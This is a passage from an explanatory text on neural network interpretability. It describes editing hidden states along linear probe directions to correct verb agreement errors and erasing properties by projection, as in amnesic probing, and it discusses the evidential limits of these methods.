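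### Changing a direction instead of single units

If several units carry the same information, a researcher can change them together by moving the hidden state in one direction, such as the one given by the weights of a linear diagnostic classifier. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) used a classifier's weights to correct agreement errors in an English LSTM language model with two layers of 650 units.

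Their classifiers predicted whether the main verb should be singular or plural. In sentences where the model later chose the wrong verb, this information was often already wrong at the subject. They therefore stopped the model after the subject, changed its hidden states and memory cells so that the classifiers' predictions moved towards the correct label, and let it continue. For a logistic classifier with weights $w$, predicted probability $p$ and correct label $y$, a gradient step on the usual log loss is

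$$h' = h + \eta\,(y - p)\,w$$

They used a step size $\eta$ of 0.5. If the correct label is 1 and the classifier gives it a probability of 0.3, the state moves by $0.35w$. If the probability is already 0.95, it moves by only $0.025w$. Every unit with a non-zero weight changes, so the researcher doesn't have to choose a group.

Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on ordinary sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense sentences with the same grammar. The first gain is only three more correct answers out of 41. The second is 18 more out of 369, but the nonsense sentences are variants of the same 41, so they are not fully independent.

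Several words after the intervention, the classifiers were also still more accurate than without it, including those applied to the gates, which Giulianelli and colleagues had not changed directly. The probabilities of other words stayed nearly the same, which is evidence against general disruption.

The intervention requires the correct answer in advance, so it isn't a practical way to improve the model. Giulianelli and colleagues didn't report two tests that would strengthen the evidence that the model uses the direction. If it does, moving the state towards the wrong label should produce more agreement errors, and moving it the same distance in a random direction should have little effect.

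Kniazev and Fijalkow used probes to detect whether a digit was already present in a given row, column or box. When the model was about to place a digit, they replaced the values along the three relevant directions with those from the state after the placement, which indicate that the digit is already there. They predicted that the model would choose a different placement if it used these directions.

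At the fourth layer, which was the most sensitive, the logit of the original placement fell by about 25, and the model's first choice changed in more than 99% of cases. In 73% of those cases, the new choice was a valid placement on the original board. A model that had broken down would be unlikely to choose valid placements this often, but the altered state may not always have been coherent, since the other 27% of new choices were invalid there.

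### Erasing a property

Instead of changing a property's value, a researcher can try to erase it. For a direction $w$, the projection

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\,w$$

removes the part of the state that the classifier reads. In the two-unit network, a classifier with equal weights on both copies gives $w = (1, 1)$. The projection turns the state (1, 1) into (0, 0), so both copies disappear at once and the network's accuracy falls to 50%.

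A classifier that puts all its weight on the first unit gives $w = (1, 0)$, and the projection removes only that copy. The researcher can then train a new classifier on the projected states to find and remove the second copy, and repeat this until no linear classifier does better than guessing. This finds redundant linear information without testing thousands of pairs of units.

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) erased information such as part of speech from the representations of BERT, a model that predicts missing words. It then passed the result to the word-prediction layer and measured how the predictions changed. It found that high probe accuracy for a property does not mean that the model uses that property for its main task. Because the erasure came directly before the prediction layer, no later layers could compensate as they did in the Hydra experiments.

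Erasure can still cause unspecific damage. If it takes 50 directions to remove part of speech, the predictions may get worse because the state has lost 50 dimensions. Removing 50 random directions provides a comparison, much as ablating random groups of units does, but it doesn't control for correlated properties. In a dataset where most plural subjects are people, erasing number also erases some of the information about whether the subject is a person, and either loss could change the predictions.

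A linear method can also leave non-linearly encoded information intact. In the small GRUs that stored each token at a different scale, linear classifiers couldn't read the sequence from the final state, so repeated projection would have stopped while the network could still reproduce the sequence.

Successful erasure also does not identify the units that the network uses. In the three-unit network of the first section, it would remove the bit from unit 2 as well, even though the decoder never reads that unit.
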